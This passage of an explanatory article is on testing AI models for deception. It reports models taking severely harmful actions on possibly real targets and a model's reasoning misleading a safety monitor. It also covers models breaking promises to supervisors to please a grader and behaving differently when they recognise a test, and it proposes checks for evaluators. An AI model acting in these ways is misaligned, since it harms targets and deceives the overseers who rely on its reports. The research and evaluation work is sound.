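The results are clearest for Opus 4.7, whose behaviour depended on whether it had authorisation, a distinction that the original prompt had not spelled out. A sign that it lacked permission changed what it did. More evidence that the company was real did not, so a tester who guessed that the model had mistaken it for a simulated one would probably have been wrong. Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. It went ahead while admitting that the target might be real, so its stated confidence in the simulation can't fully explain what it did. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped it in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder came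 last, but in only 40 per cent when three more of the model's own turns followed. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal states using natural language autoencoders, which put such states into English. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested a real one. These descriptions can be false, so the result doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or rationalising, and Anthropic treats it as weak evidence of unspoken doubt.

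The model's account of its situation could mislead other systems too. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the chain of thought, and about half when it couldn't.

Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only when they had written that the environment was fake, which this time was true. The lower rates are encouraging, but a simulation that a model recognises can't show what it would do if it believed the target was real.

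### Instilling a belief instead of assuming it

Højmark and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by changing what a model believed before they tested it. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's said the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The researchers kept this information out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test.

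If G is the grader, D the developer and R the rate of some behaviour f, the measure is

gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f).

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour shifts towards what the grader supposedly wants. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3, from the run without safety training, broke it 87 per cent of the time when the grader supposedly wanted the task finished and 9 per cent when the grader supposedly wanted honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early version from the same run, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points.

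The two parties have to disagree because models infer what one party wants from what they know about the other. In earlier trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law. If the documents described only what the grader wants, a model that serves users could infer that users want the same thing, and so look as if it served the grader.

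The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They also tested four versions of o3 on harmless choices of coding style. The gap grew during training when one of the two parties was the grader, but changed comparatively little when neither was. This makes it unlikely that the gap grew only because later versions were better at absorbing documents.

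Smith and colleagues warn that such training doesn't always instil the intended belief, so testers have to check for that belief as they would for any other. A large gap shows that the documents changed something that affects behaviour, but not that the model's concept of a grader matches the researchers'. Højmark and colleagues list this possible "ontology mismatch" among their limitations. They expect capable models to represent graders, users and developers because all three matter in training, but concede that more reinforcement learning might produce concepts that documents can't easily express. A small gap is harder to interpret, since the model may give no weight to the grader or may have failed to recall the documents during the task.

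### Checks for evaluators

A tester can begin by writing down the belief that a label attributes to the model. For the trading test, the description might be that the model represents a manager who doesn't know about the tip and will believe the model's denial. A rival description is that the model represents a story in which a trading program lies. Both descriptions predict the same denial in the original scenario, so more runs of that scenario won't distinguish between them.

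The tester can then change the scenario so that the two descriptions predict different behaviour, for example by adding that the manager has already seen the tip. A model that was trying to mislead the manager would then have little reason to deny it, while a model continuing a story about a liar might deny it anyway. As with the dog and its sceptical owner, one result is only suggestive, so several variations are better. Some should change features that neither description treats as important, to show how much the behaviour varies for other reasons. A baseline also helps, as the 55.50 per cent in CoinRun showed.

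Internal evidence can help when behaviour is ambiguous, provided the tester changes the internal state as well as measuring it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. For the trading test, the tester would look for an internal state that differs between fictional and real conversations, change it, and see whether the denials become more or less frequent.

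A published result can state the belief attributed to the model and the evidence for it. "The model deceived its manager in 30 per cent of runs" states neither. A tester could instead report that the model falsely denied having the tip in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent when the scenario said that the manager already knew about it.
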